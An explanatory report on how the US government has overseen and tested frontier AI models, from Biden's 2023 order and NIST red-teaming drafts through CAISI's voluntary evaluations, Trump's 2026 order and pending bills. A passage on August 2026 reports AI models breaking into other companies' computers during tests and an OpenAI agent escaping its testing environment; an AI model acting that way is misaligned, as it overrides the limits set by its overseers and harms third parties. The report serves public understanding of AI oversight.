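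NIST's list does not mention a change to the red-teaming advice. In the second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), independence from the developer is one of several things to consider when choosing a red team, alongside expertise and diversity of perspectives. A developer using its own employees as the red team could follow this draft more easily than the first. The second draft also has a paragraph on how government agencies could study sensitive risks in classified settings and help develop assessment methods. It does not assign them to test each model or approve its release.

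NIST accepted comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 until 15 March 2025 but does not appear to have finished the document. As of early December 2026, that draft was still the latest item about it on the news list of NIST's AI center, the institute's successor. A March presentation by NIST (2026) covered three newer guidelines in the same series, on automated evaluations, statistics and monitoring after release, but not AI 800-1.

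The center returned to part of the same subject in November 2026, when it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI system (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the term the center now uses.

### How much self-reported results are worth

A company that reports on its own tests chooses what to test, who does the testing and how hard they try. Under BIS's proposal, a developer could have given two employees a week to look for biological risks and then truthfully reported that they had found none. BIS could have asked about their methods, and a good official might have spotted the weakness, but BIS would not have had the model to repeat the test.

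The AI Safety Institute's first draft supports this objection. In it, the Institute warned that attackers may spend more time on a model than its evaluators do, and that there were few good ways to judge whether safeguards would work in real conditions. The Institute also recommended using independent red teams, advice that would make little sense if a developer's own results were enough.

Several commenters wanted BIS to have other sources of information. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed broader quarterly reports to give "a more valid representation" of red-teaming results. It also wanted a confidential reporting channel for workers at AI companies. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested letting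 company staff and third parties report voluntarily. Either channel might have exposed a company's careless testing without the government running its own tests.

Supporters of the reports could reply that the government had known even less before, with no regular way to find out who was training the largest models, how well they guarded the weights or whether they had tested for anything dangerous. Going beyond the DPA's power to demand information would probably have required a new law. The Center for AI Policy took roughly this position in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), welcoming the "valuable visibility" the reports would give and urging Congress to authorize them explicitly.

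BIS's proposed rule did not tell companies to follow NIST's guidelines, which stayed in draft, and regular reporting never began. Anyone relying on the survey had to largely trust the companies' own testing. A report can be useful even if nobody can fully verify it, but shared guidelines would have made it easier to see when a company had tested badly.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded dozens of Biden's directives. This ended the order's instructions that Commerce require reports on models and computing clusters and that NIST write red-teaming guidelines. Work on AI 800-1 could continue for a time because Biden had also asked the AI Safety Institute for such guidance in an October 2024 national security memorandum.

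The revocation did not change the DPA. Commerce kept the general authority it had held since 2012 to conduct surveys under the act, so it could still have questioned AI companies if the new administration had wanted it to.

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House accused Biden of imposing onerous and unnecessary government control over AI development.

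"Control" is a poor description of the reporting duty, because a developer that answered BIS's questions could still train and release what it liked. The complaint about burden is stronger, because quarterly reports would have taken time and involved closely guarded secrets. But BIS estimated that the reports would affect at most 15 companies, and none of those companies had yet had to file one.

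## How voluntary government testing began and grew, from the AI Safety Institute to December 2026

The US government did test frontier models, including some unreleased ones, under agreements with their developers. The testing began under Biden, while his order was in force, and grew under Trump, who had revoked the order.

### Where the AI Safety Institute came from

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST. The order does not mention the institute or require anyone to create one.

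Reporters have often credited the order with creating the institute anyway. SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024) reported that the institute "was set up through an executive order by President Biden", and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* repeated the point in May 2026. Goldman (2026) also repeated it in a Fortune article, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, and dated the order to November 2023, the month of Harris's announcement. NIST itself wrote in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute "was established following" the order.

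"Following" is the accurate word. The reporters' mistake is small, since the order gave NIST safety work and the institute took on much of it, including the draft guidelines on misuse. But readers who believe the order created the institute, and know that the institute tests models, could wrongly infer that the order had the government test models. Huddleston can't have made this inference when she told Congress about "government-run red teaming" in March 2024, because the institute had no agreement to test any company's models until five months later.

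### The first agreements and tests

On 29 August 2024 AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said each agreement would let the institute "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release. The institute would also work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

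A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do and does not normally bind them. The announcement mentions no penalty for withholding a model and no power for the institute to delay a release. It describes the tests as "building on" Biden's order and the companies' earlier voluntary commitments. By then, 16 companies had made those commitments. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted that the agreements went further than the commitments because they let the government examine the models.

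The UK's AI Safety Institute had started earlier. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released the model in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute, FedScoop reported. The US government did not yet have an agreement to run its own pre-release tests.

The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published reports on them in November and December 2024, respectively. They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested how well Claude's safeguards held up. The institutes described their findings as preliminary because their time and resources were limited. This was full government testing, but both developers had provided their models voluntarily.

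### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, almost a year after the order, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed federal agencies to test frontier models.

The memorandum made AISI the government's main point of contact with developers for "voluntary pre- and post-public deployment testing". Within 180 days, by 22 April 2025, AISI was to pursue preliminary tests of "at least two frontier AI models" before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests had to assess whether a model could:

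- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automate the development of other models with these abilities.

Other agencies received classified work. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop rapid tests of how far a model could assist cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which led on nuclear risk, was to seek a similar capability for nuclear and radiological dangers, including "an interface for enabling human-led red-teaming". It had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving one. Its staff were to test the model mostly without modification and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training) that might make it better at dangerous tasks.

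The memorandum is better evidence for the claim than anything in the order itself. In it, the president told federal agencies to prepare to red-team frontier models, and according to its first paragraph, it fulfills section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110. It is fair to say that the order led to a directive for the government to test models.

That is still a weaker claim, for two reasons. First, Section 4.8 called for a memorandum about the use of AI by the military, intelligence agencies and adversaries, but not for tests of commercial models, which Biden's staff added later. Second, the tests still depended on the developers, because the memorandum describes both the classified and the unclassified tests as voluntary, and the Energy Department's 30 days began only once a model "has been made available".

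The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration was already working with Anthropic during 2024 to check whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information. The order had directed the department to build tools for this kind of evaluation, so it may have encouraged the work, but it did not require Anthropic to take part.

### From AISI to CAISI

Testing continued after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, because the agreements had never relied on the order's legal force. Later that year, his administration renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios reported that the center looked likely to shift from AI safety to AI acceleration, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

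In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan. Goldman reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased.

Outsiders know little about what those evaluations found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. CAISI's budget was also small. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

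Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit specializing in machine learning security, told Goldman that the foxes might end up guarding the chicken house. His group had identified 23 security risks inside the "black box" of frontier models, where only the vendors could manage them. Government testing partly meets this objection, because federal staff can run a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's report. But running a model doesn't show them how the company trained it, and the company still decides whether to give them access.

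### Trump's own order on testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. This alarmed officials in an administration that had until then opposed most AI regulation. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which future models would come out only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Biden had made a similar promise at the signing ceremony for Executive Order 14110 in 2023.

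The Trump administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped them (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Trump called off a signing of the order planned for 21 May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with each model, and the final version cut this to 30.

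He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the NSA uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
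3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

An NPR story, NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, described the 30 days as coming before a model's public release. The order counts them from the release to trusted partners, which could be earlier. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

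Of the two orders, therefore, only Trump's provides for government testing of frontier models, and only Biden's put duties on developers. Neither president ordered companies to submit to federal tests, but someone who half-remembers both orders could easily combine them and think one did.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supported the new order but found gaps in it. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, O'Brien argued that the NSA should also consider models that companies keep for internal use, since developers often use their most capable models long before releasing them. His colleague Theo Bearman wanted the definition of a covered model to take account of biological and nuclear risks as well as hacking. Bearman also doubted that government staff alone could keep up with the number of new models, and noted that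 outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

The agencies were also short of staff or expertise. CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), and the Treasury had little expertise in AI beyond bank security.

### How voluntary the testing was

On paper, a developer could refuse to take part or could release a model over the government's objections, but in practice it might hesitate. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The bureau, which had surveyed AI companies for Biden, now relied on its power over exports of sensitive technology. It apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole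 in the models' restrictions, the Brennan Center reported, and the new classified tests did not yet exist.

The Defense Department had also labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. The Brennan Center argued that developers knew they could face legal and financial trouble if they released a model without the government's approval.

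Neither action forced Anthropic to submit a model for testing. But both show that the government can hurt a developer through powers unrelated to an order on AI safety, and companies that have seen this happen have a good reason to agree when officials ask for access. The same pressure could have existed under Biden, since export controls are much older than either order, but his administration did not use them in this way against an American developer's released model.

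### What has happened since August 2026

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the administration had finalized the voluntary tests of hacking ability. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported for Reuters that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. Anthropic's models did so during cybersecurity tests, and an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment.

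The official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report results. The White House also did not release the framework document or say when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It still had not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There may be good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but those reasons apply less to the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result.

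On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Technology companies signed a separate accord with the administration the same day (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) described the accord as a voluntary framework for self-regulation.

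CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) that the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Developers might be slower to share unreleased models with testers who answer to the president's aides, and the public might have less reason to trust the results.

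The accord's first deadlines came in December. Officials from the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a Semafor report that called the accord "nonbinding". Auditors hired by a company are part of company testing, even if the White House set the deadline for hiring them. The arrangement resembles the promise of independent testing that seven developers made to Biden in July 2023.

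### How coverage in 2026 described Biden's order

Trump's change of course led reporters to revisit the order he had revoked. Goldman described its main requirement correctly, writing that it used the Defense Production Act to make companies training the largest models "share certain safety testing results with the government". Her headline, that Trump's team was about to implement "many of the same policies" as Biden, was less exact, because the plan Hassett had described that morning had no counterpart in Biden's order. The plan was closer to AISI's voluntary agreements, which CAISI had maintained throughout.

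The Congressional Research Service was more careful, saying only that "certain tasks" in the two orders were similar. NHPR reported that the Biden White House had "pushed for federal oversight", which is true but could mean anything from a survey to a licensing system. Trump's order referred to "bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers, echoing a complaint the Trump administration had made in January 2025.

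### The bills before Congress

Some members of Congress wanted to make government testing compulsory. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported Trump's order but told reporters "I would go farther". In September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department conduct mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call. People wrongly say Biden's order required similar reviews.

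By early December 2026 there were three broader proposals, none of them yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

| Measure | Who tests the models | Can the government block a release? |
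|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Developers, who report their results | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent verification organizations | Yes, if a model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organizations | Yes, every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

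Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the current version of the FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but he has not formally joined the revised bill.

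Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Their claim is hard to reconcile with section 3(c) of Trump's order, which expressly disclaims licensing, but the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic makes it easier to understand.

The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, goes furthest beyond Biden's order. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test a model before its developer could use it, even internally. The model would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also make a developer limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues thought this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

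Congress can impose such duties directly, without relying on the Defense Production Act, but the bills would take time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.
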